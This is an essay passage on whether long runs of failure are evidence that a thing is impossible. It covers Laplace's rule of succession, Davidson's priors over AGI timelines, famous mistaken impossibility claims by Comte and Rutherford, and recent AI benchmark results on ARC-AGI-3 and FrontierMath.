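A desk has a known number of drawers, but years of research have no obvious last one. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a formula for an open-ended series of trials. He assumed that every trial has the same chance of success, *p*, and that before the first trial every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

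(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule of succession works as if someone had already seen one success and one failure before the trials began. If all *n* trials have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2), so after 64 failures it is 1 in 66.

The chance that the next *m* trials will also all fail is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 64 failures, the chance of 16 more in a row is 80 per cent, of 65 more is 50 per cent, and of 6,435 more is 1 per cent. If the trials continue without end, the chance that they all fail is zero, even after a million or a billion failures. Someone who relies on the rule alone must therefore be certain that the thing will eventually exist if people keep trying.

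This certainty comes from the starting assumption. If *p* is even slightly above zero, an endless series of trials is bound to include a success, so "never" requires *p* to be exactly zero. Laplace spread the probability evenly over all values from 0 to 1, so no single value, zero included, received any. Failures move the probability towards zero but can't put any of it on zero itself. In the coverage formula, the rule sets *q* to 0, which puts the person using it in the same position as Holmes with his busts.

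The same defect makes it impossible to learn a law of nature. In papers published from 1919, the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and the physicist Harold Jeffreys pointed out that if the first *n* of *N* cases have fitted a law, Laplace's assumption gives the law a probability of only (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1). Scientists would have to examine half of all the cases that will ever exist before the law became as likely as not, yet physicists accept the conservation of energy after examining a minute fraction of its cases. Wrinch and Jeffreys concluded that a law needs a probability of its own before any evidence comes in. For the claim that a thing can never exist, this means giving *q* some value above zero.

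The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's system of inductive logic also gave zero probability to a universal law in an infinite world. He accepted this result and replied that people can manage without such laws. An engineer building a bridge needs the laws of mechanics to hold only for that bridge and a few others, and these finite predictions can be very probable. Carnap's answer works for an investor who wants to know whether a machine will exist by 2040, but not for someone who asks whether the machine is impossible. A person who has ruled out "never" in advance cannot then claim that the evidence is against it.

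### Davidson's calculation for artificial general intelligence

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), applied these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone in 2021 who knew how much effort people had put into AI since a workshop at Dartmouth College started the field in 1956, and that nobody had built AGI, but who knew nothing about what AI systems could do. He asked what that person should have believed about AGI.

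If each year since 1956 is a trial, 64 trials had failed by 2020, and the rule of succession gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule would have given the new field of AI an even chance of success in its first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. He compares the rule to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month, even though we know before a building goes up that most last longer.

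He therefore replaced Laplace's one half with a smaller first-trial probability, 1/*N*. With Laplace's other settings unchanged, the chance of success after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). Davidson looked at how often people had achieved other ambitious technical goals, developed technologies that changed society and proved famous mathematical conjectures. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. Starting from 1/300, the 64 failures lower the yearly chance only to 1/364.

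Like Laplace's rule, this rule makes eventual success certain, so Davidson also gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, 10 per cent in his central estimate. If AGI is possible, the probability that the first *n* trials all fail is (*N* − 1)/(*N* − 1 + *n*). Coverage is 1 minus that, or *n*/(*N* − 1 + *n*), and the coverage formula gives the remaining figures. The figures below are calculated from his inputs of 64 failures and a 10 per cent weight, but he does not report them.

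| First-trial probability | Coverage after 64 failures | Weight on impossibility, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 6% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 18% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 39% | 15% |
| 1/20 | 77% | 33% |
| 1/10 | 88% | 47% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 88% |

The same 64 failures can thus leave someone's credence that AGI is impossible at 12 per cent or raise it to 88, depending on how soon she expected AGI. A few decades without it are no surprise if she expected it to take centuries. But if she gave it an even chance in the first year, so many failures would be very unlikely unless AGI were impossible. Davidson reports a similar calculation in which a starting credence of 20 per cent rises to 23 per cent if the first-year chance is 1/300, and to 67 per cent if it is 1/10.

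Davidson considers the largest of these increases implausible, and takes them as a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20. A sceptic could object that this is circular, because the dispute is about how much the failures should count. Davidson has a separate reason, which is that big projects seldom succeed at once. That is enough to reject Laplace's one half, but it is a weaker argument against 1/20, which implies an even chance of success within 19 years. An optimist could have held that view in 1956, and 64 years later she should have tripled the probability she gave to impossibility.

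She might also conclude that AGI is harder than she thought. If someone gave 10 per cent to impossibility in 1956 and divided the rest equally between first-trial probabilities of 1/2 and 1/300, her weight on impossibility after 64 failures would be 21 per cent. That is far below 88 per cent, because the failures are almost as likely if AGI is possible but very hard as they are if it is impossible. Nearly all the rest of her weight would be on the 1/300 option.

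Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had made a related point in *Intelligence Explosion* in 2012. They imagined a coin tossed once a year, with AI arriving the first time it lands heads. If the chance of heads were 10 per cent, the probability of 56 years without AI would be only 0.3 per cent. But those 56 years hardly help to distinguish a coin expected to take 200 years from one expected to take 2 million, and they don't distinguish the second coin from one that never lands heads. Long failure is therefore good evidence that a technology won't arrive soon and easily, but much weaker evidence that it will never arrive rather than arrive late.

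### What counts as a trial

AGI research has no obvious equivalent of a coin toss, so critics can fairly ask what a "trial" of AGI is, and what happened in the first one. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a sympathetic guide to the report, points out that results from Laplace's rule change with the length of a trial. Davidson's figures show that the rule implies a 91 per cent chance of AGI in the first ten years if a trial lasts one year, 83 per cent if it lasts two years, and 99 per cent if it lasts a month. The chances differ even though the choice of trial length has no effect on how fast research proceeds.

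Davidson answers that the problem disappears if people first decide how likely success was over some longer period. If they give AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the first 20 years of AI research, the first-trial probability is 1/181 with yearly trials and 1/2161 with monthly trials. In both cases, the probability of AGI arriving within the first 64 years is 26 per cent.

The "first trial" then need not refer to anything that happened in 1956. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to an even chance that AGI would arrive within 299 years. People can discuss whether that was reasonable without believing in yearly trials, and Davidson says the trials are a convenient way to construct a probability distribution over the time needed. But the difficulty is then how to choose the 299 years. Epoch AI notes that the method depends very heavily on this choice, and that Davidson made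 it by subjectively selecting comparable cases.

Larger changes in the definition of a trial do affect the answer. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1 per cent increase in AI researchers' total work, or as a 1 per cent increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4 per cent with calendar years, 8 per cent with researchers' work and 15 per cent with computing power. Both inputs were growing fast, so many of these trials would fall between 2020 and 2036. He had no decisive reason to prefer one definition and gave the three equal weight.

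The starting date also matters. As Epoch AI observes, if the count began in antiquity and every year had the same chance, AGI would have been as likely to appear in ancient Rome as today. Davidson therefore gives early years less weight, in line with the smaller population or slower economic growth of the time. He also considered starting in 2000, because until about then people could not afford as much computing power as a human brain uses. That leaves 20 failures by 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, those failures barely change an initial 10 per cent probability that AGI is impossible. Even with Laplace's one half, they raise it to 70 per cent rather than 88.

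If computers were too slow for AGI throughout the twentieth century, then attempts to build it in those years were certain to fail whether or not it is possible in principle. Those failures are therefore not evidence that AGI can never exist, however hard people tried. Anyone who counts years of failure as evidence for "never" has to show that AGI, if it is possible at all, could have been built with the means available in those years.

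A constant yearly chance of success is also unrealistic, as Davidson admits. He compared it with a model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, which makes early success almost impossible. After a few decades, the two models gave yearly chances within a factor of two of each other. The results were this close because, in the second model, he assumed only that the work was unfinished, without specifying how many steps remained.

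That restriction is the method's most serious limitation, because partial results are evidence too. If a thing is possible, people who work on it will often produce cruder versions first, so a long effort without any suggests impossibility more than a long effort with several. A claim of no present progress can therefore make impossibility more likely, provided that people would recognise progress if they saw it, while signs of progress make it less likely. Davidson deliberately excluded both to give readers a starting point that they could adjust.

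In 2021 his central estimate was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, within a range of 1 to 18 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance by 2100. If nobody had built AGI by 2025, his estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6 per cent.

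## What the record of past impossibility claims shows

Davidson's estimates for AGI depended on which past cases he compared it with. People who answer a claim that something will never exist by listing experts who were wrong also choose their past cases, though they seldom say how. Perhaps the best-known list is in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) by Arthur C. Clarke, a British science-fiction writer who had argued for space flight long before anyone achieved it.

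### Clarke's two kinds of failure

Clarke thought that experts who wrongly call things impossible fail in one of two ways. He called the first a failure of nerve, in which the expert has all the relevant facts but cannot see, or will not accept, what follows from them. Newcomb is one of his examples, because the means of flight were already available when Newcomb wrote. Most of his other examples concern rockets. An abridged version of Clarke's chapter on this failure appears in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017).

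In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton argued that nobody could shoot anything to the moon. A gram of matter needs about 15,180 calories to escape the earth's gravity, but a gram of nitroglycerine supplies fewer than 1,500. Arthur C. Clarke answered that the fuel can burn near the ground and pass its energy to a much smaller payload, so only the payload has to escape. Bickerton's figures therefore showed only that a rocket needs at least ten times as much nitroglycerine as payload.

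The Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell made a subtler mistake in 1941. He calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off for every pound it carried to the moon and back. Clarke put the correct figure at roughly one ton. He found nothing wrong with Campbell's mathematics, but Campbell had assumed a wasteful path and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel countering gravity. The Smithsonian Institution had published better results by the American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard years earlier.

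P. E. Cleator, who founded the British Interplanetary Society, used the parallel-case argument in his book on rockets, reminding readers that people had once thought heavier-than-air flight impossible. The astronomer Richard van der Riet Woolley, one of Clarke's experts, reviewed the book in *Nature* in 1936 and replied that such an analogy "may be misleading", and that he believed this one was. Woolley was right that the history of aeroplanes could not show that rockets would reach space, but he was wrong to think that rockets faced difficulties too fundamental to overcome.

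The second kind of error is a failure of imagination, and Clarke thought it less blameworthy. The expert reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital one that is still undiscovered. Clarke's main examples, in the chapter abridged in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke*, are the philosopher Auguste Comte and the physicist Ernest Rutherford.

The same chapter contains Clarke's three laws. The first is that a distinguished but elderly scientist who says something is possible is almost certainly right, but one who says something is impossible "is very probably wrong." The second is that people can discover the limits of the possible only by going a little way past them into the impossible. The third is that nobody can tell a sufficiently advanced technology from magic. Only the first is about how far to trust experts, and a few striking examples can't establish it because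 it is a claim about how often such scientists are wrong.

### Comte on the composition of the stars

In *Cours de philosophie positive* (1835), Comte wrote that people could determine the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the heavenly bodies, but could never study their chemical composition by any means. English versions, such as the one in UNLV's *Auguste Comte portrait*, usually translate his word *astres* as "the stars". The word also includes the planets, and Comte made the same claim about the atmosphere of Venus.

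Auguste Comte reasoned that sight is the only human sense that reaches the heavenly bodies, so people can never answer a question about them unless it comes down to visual observation. He thought people could learn their shapes and movements this way, but never their chemistry or average temperatures, although he expected some readers to find the claim about temperature too strict.

Comte claimed that this limit held in principle. He called it absolute and contrasted it with a second limit, that astronomers should mostly confine themselves to the solar system, which held only in the present state of knowledge. But he based the absolute limit on human senses, not on a law about stars. He did not use the argument from absence either, since he never mentioned any failed attempts to analyse starlight.

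Comte was more careful than his reputation suggests. He warned that anyone who tries to fix the exact limits of knowledge will almost inevitably put them too near or too far away. He noted that someone who knows no mathematics doesn't see how anyone could measure the distance to a planet, while someone who knows a little accepts that but denies that anyone could weigh one. He therefore proposed that people will eventually answer any question that clearly comes down to visual observation, but will never answer one that clearly needs some other method. If neither is clear, he said, they should suspend judgment until they know more.

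Astronomers learned what the stars are made of by looking at them. Each chemical element absorbs light of particular colours, so a gas between a hot source and an observer leaves a pattern of dark lines in the spectrum that identifies the gas. Science in the net's *Possible?* points out that Joseph Fraunhofer had recorded more than 500 of these lines in sunlight some twenty years before Comte wrote. Nobody could explain them until about 1859, when Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen matched some of them to elements in the laboratory.

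Comte was right that astronomers had only light to work with, at least for the stars, but wrong about what they could learn from it. By his own rule he should have suspended judgment, because he had no reason to think that a body's chemistry leaves no visible trace. Clarke excused him because nobody could have imagined the spectroscope. That seems too generous, since spectral lines had already been described in print, but nobody in 1835 could have known that astronomers would use them to work out the chemistry of celestial bodies.

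In the same lesson, Comte predicted that astronomers would soon measure the distances to several stars. Friedrich Bessel measured the first in 1838. People who quote Comte's mistake seldom mention this prediction.

### Rutherford on atomic energy

On 11 September 1933, Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed 25 years of work on it at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature*, summarised one of his remarks as a warning that hopes of getting power from changing one element into another were "the merest moonshine".

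*The Times* gave a fuller version, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces. In it, Rutherford says a single reaction might release far more energy than the incoming proton supplied, but that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". He calls the method poor and inefficient, and says anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine.

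At the same meeting, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described the machine he had in mind. It fired protons with energies of up to 700,000 electronvolts at light elements such as lithium. When a proton splits a lithium nucleus, the reaction releases about 17 million electronvolts, some 25 times the energy the machine gave that proton. To break even, at least one proton in 25 would have had to split a nucleus, but only about one in many millions did.

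Rutherford was right about that method, and he did not say in either report that the energy could never be released. In a broadcast lecture he said only that there seemed little prospect of a new source of power from these processes. His last remark in *The Times* is more general, and he was wrong if he meant it to cover every possible way of transforming atoms. Neither report gives an argument for such a broad claim.

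Two days after the speech, the Ashburton Guardian in New Zealand printed a simpler version of the story, cabled from London. *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments "had proved" such hopes to be moonshine. It also reported that scientists had split the atom into at least eighty constituents, apparently a garbled reference to the eighty or so chemical elements.

Clarke thought that Rutherford had overlooked the possibility of a reaction that releases more energy than is needed to start it. If *The Times* reported him correctly, Rutherford already knew of such reactions, but not of one that causes more reactions of the same kind. Later in 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed by the word "moonshine", thought of using neutrons, which a nucleus does not repel because they have no electric charge. If each neutron that struck a nucleus released more than one new neutron, the process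 would continue without anyone having to supply each projectile. In 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for a suitable reaction, the fission of uranium, and the first reactor ran in Chicago four years later.

Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* adds that Rutherford understood how much energy the nucleus contains and feared that people would release it before they had learned to live in peace. The historian John Jenkin suggests that Rutherford deliberately played down the prospect. Such a motive would be hard to prove, but if Jenkin is right, the famous remark was not an honest forecast and should not count as an error of judgment.

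### What lists of famous errors leave out

Clarke defended Edison's light bulb by remarking that it was not some wild dream "like perpetual motion". He evidently thought that those who called perpetual motion impossible were right, but he did not count them, or the Paris Academy's decision of 1775, when he formulated his first law. *Science in the net* does mention one claim of impossibility that held up. In 2011 some physicists reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and further checks supported the sceptics who had said this was impossible.

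Suppose experts have declared 1,000 things impossible, and people have since built 50 of them. A book about those 50 would describe an expert's mistake in every case, even though only 5 per cent of the experts' claims have been proved wrong.

The true error rate may be higher than 5 per cent, because some of the other 950 things may be possible even though nobody has built them yet. Events can refute a verdict of "never", but waiting can't finally confirm one, however long people wait. Only a proof or a well-tested law can do that. If such arguments have confirmed 200 of the verdicts, 750 are still open, and the error rate depends on how many of those are wrong:

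| Open verdicts that are wrong | Wrong verdicts in all | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5% |
| 250 | 300 | 30% |
| 750 | 800 | 80% |

The book would be the same in all three cases, so its author could not narrow the range by adding detail about the 50 or finding more dismissive quotations.

Building a thing proves that it is possible, but no amount of waiting proves that it is impossible. So if we score only the claims that events have settled, everyone who said "possible" was right and everyone who said "impossible" was wrong. Clarke's first law would therefore seem to fit the evidence even if scientists had guessed at random.

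It is also often unclear whether a verdict has been refuted. In December 1945, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket with an atomic bomb was "impossible for many years". Clarke included this claim among the failures of nerve. Soviet engineers first flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957, nearly twelve years later. Bush had not said that such a weapon was impossible in principle, so whether he was wrong depends on whether twelve years is "many" and whether the early missiles were as accurate as those he described.

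Clarke also quoted a biographer of Babbage who wrote in the 1880s that the Analytical Engine would "doubtless" remain a theoretical possibility for ever. Clarke considered this refuted because thousands of computers were working on Babbage's principles. But nobody has completed an Analytical Engine, so the biographer has been right so far about that machine. Whether his forecast counts as an error depends on whether it was about that engine or about computers in general.

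### Laughter and expert judgment

Evans describes two opposite fallacies. One is to dismiss a new device because it doesn't work or looks like a toy, and the other is to reply that people always say that. He thinks neither remark has any predictive value, and quotes Carl Sagan's observation that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

By the law of likelihood, laughter at an invention is evidence about its prospects only if people laugh at future successes and future failures at different rates. Suppose they laugh at nine out of ten of each. Their laughter at a new invention is then no evidence either way, and pointing out that they laughed at the Wright brothers doesn't change this, since they laughed just as often at inventions that failed.

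Suppose experts call 90 per cent of impossible things impossible, but also call 10 per cent of possible things impossible. When they say that something is impossible, the odds that it really is rise ninefold. Yet if they judged 500 possible things, they would wrongly dismiss 50 of them, enough for a long list of mistakes. Such a list is therefore consistent with experts being well worth listening to.

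Evans's claim is too strong if he means to include things that many people have long tried to make by different methods. But he is discussing early devices, and for those he recommends asking for a theory of why they will or won't improve. In the late nineteenth century, the inventor Hiram Maxim believed he had solved every problem of flight except the engine, because he could not make a steam engine light enough for its power. The internal combustion engine then solved that problem. Evans does not think this makes Maxim's position a good one, since hoping for an unknown invention at an unknown date is not a plan. A sceptic who said in 1890 that steam engines were too heavy would have had a fairly good theory, but it would not have covered other kinds of engine.

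### Many routes to the same goal

That sceptic would have made the mistake that the independent writer Gwern, in *Technology Forecasting*, considers typical of critics. They find a step in the current plan that will probably fail and conclude that the goal is out of reach, even though any route that works would do. People who wanted to fly tried hot air, light gases, propellers, jets and rockets, and did not care that none of these resembled a bird's wing. The managers of the Manhattan Project paid for several ways of producing material for the first atomic bombs because they did not know which would work.

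Suppose that a project has three necessary steps, and that the favourite method for each has a 30 per cent chance of working. A critic who multiplies these chances gives the project less than a 3 per cent chance of success. But if engineers have four methods for each step, each with an independent 30 per cent chance, they have a 76 per cent chance of completing a given step and a 44 per cent chance of completing all three.

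The extra methods would add little if they all shared one weakness, as the perpetual motion wheels did. Gwern accepts that one obstacle can sometimes block every route. A critic could refute cryonics, for example, by showing that the brain loses all the relevant information within minutes or hours of death. Multiplying the chances of dying in a hospital, being frozen quickly and the cryonics company staying solvent would not refute it, since a person who misses one of these steps might still be revived some other way.

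He also thinks that some goals have a single bottleneck. One proposed method of producing highly selected human genomes requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there may be only one effective way to do that. A rival method, building a genome from its chemical parts, can use any of several techniques, so he expects it to succeed first.

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, two of his examples, are famous partly because they succeeded. They show that trying several routes can work, but not how often it does. Anyone who wants to say how many routes there are to a new goal must name some of them.

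### The pessimistic induction

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar inference. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed once-successful theories that scientists now reject, including the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston and the theory that heat is a fluid. People often conclude from such cases that today's successful theories are probably false too, an argument known as the pessimistic induction. People reason the same way about impossibility claims when they infer that experts are probably wrong now because experts were confident and wrong in the past.

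P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender replied in 2004 that this argument neglects a base rate, the share of true theories among all those that scientists might consider. They said the same of the rival argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were false. Suppose, for example, that every true theory succeeds and that one false theory in ten does too. If 500 of 1,000 candidate theories are true, then 500 true theories and 50 false ones succeed, so only 9 per cent of the successful theories are false. If only 10 are true, then 10 true theories and 99 false ones succeed, so 91 per cent of the successful theories are false. In either case, a historian could compile a long list of successful but false theories.

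Magnus and Callender thought nobody had a way to find this base rate, and recommended arguing about particular theories instead. The same advice applies to impossibility claims, because nobody has measured the relevant base rate for them either, which is the share of things experts have been asked to judge that are in fact impossible.

A verdict of impossibility can remain correct after physicists abandon the theory behind it. So even if today's laws of physics are probably false, as the pessimistic induction suggests, it doesn't follow that the verdicts based on them are probably false too. Clarke imagined telling a physicist of about 1890 that two pieces of metal, suddenly brought together, would release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal. The physicist would have called this nonsense, because energy cannot come from nowhere and no chemical reaction, spring or battery could supply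 so much. He would have been wrong to think that he knew all the sources of energy, but physicists still think that it cannot come from nowhere, even though they have since completely revised their ideas of matter and energy.

Comte and Bickerton both wrongly assumed that there was no other way to get a result. Comte underestimated how much an observer could learn from light, and Bickerton assumed that the fuel had to travel with the payload. Correcting these errors didn't require giving up any law of nature. Three cases from lists of errors can't show that this is the usual pattern, but they suggest checking a new verdict of impossibility first for the claim that there is no other way.

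### Studies that score old forecasts

A few people have systematically checked old forecasts, but mostly forecasts that something would happen rather than claims that it was impossible. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century, including artificial moons to light large areas at night, programmed dreams and flying platforms for individuals. Richard Albright found in 2002 that about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications had proved correct, but fewer than half of those in the other fields. He attributed the difference mainly to steady, long-lasting improvements in the underlying technologies, such as chips.

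This design avoids the worst problem with lists of famous errors, because Kahn and Wiener chose all hundred items before anyone knew how they would turn out. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research collected and scored predictions by Clarke and two other science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein. Asimov did best, getting roughly half of his clear predictions right.

Clarke's own dated forecasts did badly in a less formal check. Future and Cosmos (2014), a blog, compared forecasts he published in 1999 with what had happened by 2014. He had expected a probe to find life on Jupiter's moon Europa in 2011 and construction of an orbiting Hilton hotel to begin in 2014. It found that almost none of the forecasts had come true except that a probe would reach Saturn, and that probe was already on its way in 1999.

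These misses don't contradict Clarke's first law. An orbiting hotel may well be possible, and his mistake was about the date. They do show that optimists have made errors too, which they can hide by quoting only their successes. The Space Review's *The perils of spaceflight prediction* notes that when someone's unlikely prediction comes true, people hail them as a seer and ask for more predictions. A forecaster who makes enough unlikely predictions can expect to get one right eventually.

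None of these studies measures how often people are wrong when they say a technology will never exist. If half of all promised technologies fail to arrive on time, we have reason to doubt the predicted dates, but we can't infer how many of the technologies are impossible.

### What a fair sample would need

A researcher who wanted to measure how often impossibility claims prove wrong might collect every statement in a dozen scientific and engineering journals from 1880 to 1930 that some specified thing could not be done, whether or not anyone did it later. The sample would include many routine claims about pumps and alloys that nobody has quoted since. It would still miss judgments that people expressed only in conversation or by refusing to fund a project, which may have been less careful than the printed ones.

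She would then record exactly what each author claimed. Rutherford's remark about protons, Bush's "many years" and Comte's "never" belong in different groups, and so do verdicts based on a law, on a calculation about one design and on past failure alone. She should sort the claims before looking up what happened, or at least have them sorted by someone who sees only the wording, because it is easy to read a claim more broadly after learning that the broad version was false. She also has to decide in advance what counts as building "the thing", or one scorer will count the Analytical Engine as a success and another will count it as a failure.

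Claims of impossibility made in 1880 have had longer to be refuted than those made in 1930, so a researcher would compare them over equal periods, such as by the share refuted within fifty years. She would report three outcomes: refuted, confirmed by a proof or a well-tested law, and still open. For the open claims, she would also need to know how hard anyone had tried to do what was called impossible, because a false claim could stand for a century if it discouraged all further attempts.

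Finally, she would need to know what experts in the same journals had called possible. Otherwise she could not tell whether experts say "impossible" more often about impossible things than about possible ones, which determines how much weight a new verdict deserves. Even then, she should compare a new verdict only with old ones that had similar grounds. A high error rate among calculations like Campbell's would be a reason to check the assumptions of the next such calculation, but not for a patent office to reconsider perpetual motion.

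## Claims that artificial intelligence can never do a thing

Turing's critics in 1950 had a long list of things that no machine would ever do, and people still add to it. Most of the newer claims are too recent to check against fifty years of results, but we can ask what supports each one. Some people say "never" because every system so far has failed. Others mean only that one kind of system will fail, usually the large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. A few argue from a law or theorem, which has to cover every way of building the thing.

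### Benchmarks that systems used to fail

Researchers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In March 2026 the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of small games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people who had never seen the games solved all 135, while every leading AI model scored below 1 per cent. Six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

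FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, has a similar history. The best system solved about 5 per cent of them in July 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a best score of 88 per cent in June 2026, and ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports 97.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September. QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that Astra then solved the last remaining problem.

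| Date | Best score, ARC-AGI-3 (standard set-up) | Best score, FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | | about 5% |
| March 2026 | 0.37% | |
| June 2026 | | 88% |
| July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | 62.7% | 97.6% |

Both rises look a little steeper than they were. Epoch AI corrected its problems in June 2026, so faulty problems may explain some of the earlier failures, but they can hardly explain a rise from 5 per cent to 88. ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency as well as success. For each level, the number of actions a good human player needed is divided by the number the system needed, and the result is squared, up to a maximum of 1. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the human therefore gets 1 per cent, so part of the rise may come from solving levels in fewer actions.

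Anyone who inferred in March that AI could never solve such games was proved wrong within six months. ARC Prize, which was offering two million dollars to whoever succeeded, had not made that inference.

A low score can also result from how a test is run. In July 2026 another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an official score of 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, in a set-up that discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the model could keep its reasoning and summarise older material, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had officially got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3 per cent, though OpenAI ran that test itself. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as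 fair if they were not made for the benchmark and all customers could use them. A sceptic who took 7.8 per cent as the limit of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do would therefore have been wrong even about that model.

Mathematics used to be a favourite example of what language models could not do, and Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that people gloated about it. OpenAI has since announced new results by Astra on ten open problems, with proofs that a computer can check. Mowshowitz warns that a checked proof may still not prove exactly what its authors claim. An OpenAI researcher added that the company had tried other major problems without success. He did not say how many, so nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate.

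These reversals are weak evidence that AI will soon do the other things it can't do now, because people don't choose benchmarks at random. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the tasks in the series as hard for AI and easy for humans, and its designers kept a task in the second version only if at least two ordinary people had solved it. A new benchmark therefore starts with low scores by design. Scores are also likely to rise afterwards, since people can do the tasks, a computer can mark the answers, and companies want to win. When systems come close to the maximum, designers write something harder. Burnham, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, presents a benchmark of 68 problems that were all still open in August 2026.

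A list of beaten benchmarks has the same defect as Clarke's list of mistaken experts. It contains only tasks that somebody could turn into a test and that developers then worked on, so it leaves out tasks for which nobody has a benchmark, such as bringing up a child or keeping a small town's trust for twenty years.

There is also some direct evidence that gains on one test do not carry over fully to others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 only tied with two other models on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. In one game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The creator of Witness thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, but he can't tell what training data Anthropic used. Astra's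 strengths are uneven too. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on the software engineering index, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize cautions that its closed and predictable games leave out the open-ended complexity of the real world.

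### Claims about one kind of design

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent decades warning AI researchers not to read too much into early success. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) takes the name of the fallacy from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People commit it when they assume that because a program does a small part of a task, more work of the same kind will complete the rest. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

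Dreyfus was right that early success doesn't guarantee eventual success. A monkey climbing a tree gets nearer the moon with each branch, but trees stop growing at about a hundred metres. But to know that a research programme will fall short in the same way, we have to know where its limit is. Early progress can also lead further, as when Babbage's Difference Engine turned out to be a step towards the computer.

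AI researchers in the 1960s were writing explicit rules for manipulating symbols. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that this approach would reach a limit, because people rely on bodily skills and a feel for what matters in a situation, which nobody can write down as rules. This limit is design-specific, so it does not rule out systems that learn from examples without anyone writing the rules, as today's neural networks do. Dreyfus later thought that such networks escaped some of his objections, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs and a human body.

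Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, limits his claim to one design. He said in 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine has to learn how the physical world behaves, for example from video, and that text contains too little information about this. In talks since 2023 he has also argued that if a model has a probability *e* of going wrong at each word, and can never recover, the probability that an answer of *n* words is right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37 per cent for 1,000 words and less than 0.01 per cent for 10,000.

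The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that a model can never recover is doubtful. A system that checks its work can correct a bad step, and Astra's computer-checked proofs suggest that long chains of correct reasoning are achievable, at least where a computer can check them. Those proofs don't affect LeCun's point about the physical world. He works on other designs, so he is not claiming that machines in general will fail.

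Chollet agrees with him about language models. Afifi-Sabet reports in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that Chollet called them a dead end for AGI and thought OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years, because money went to them instead of other ideas. If he is right, the huge spending on language models adds less to the coverage of the search for AGI than its size suggests, just as another wheel with shifting weights added little to the search for perpetual motion.

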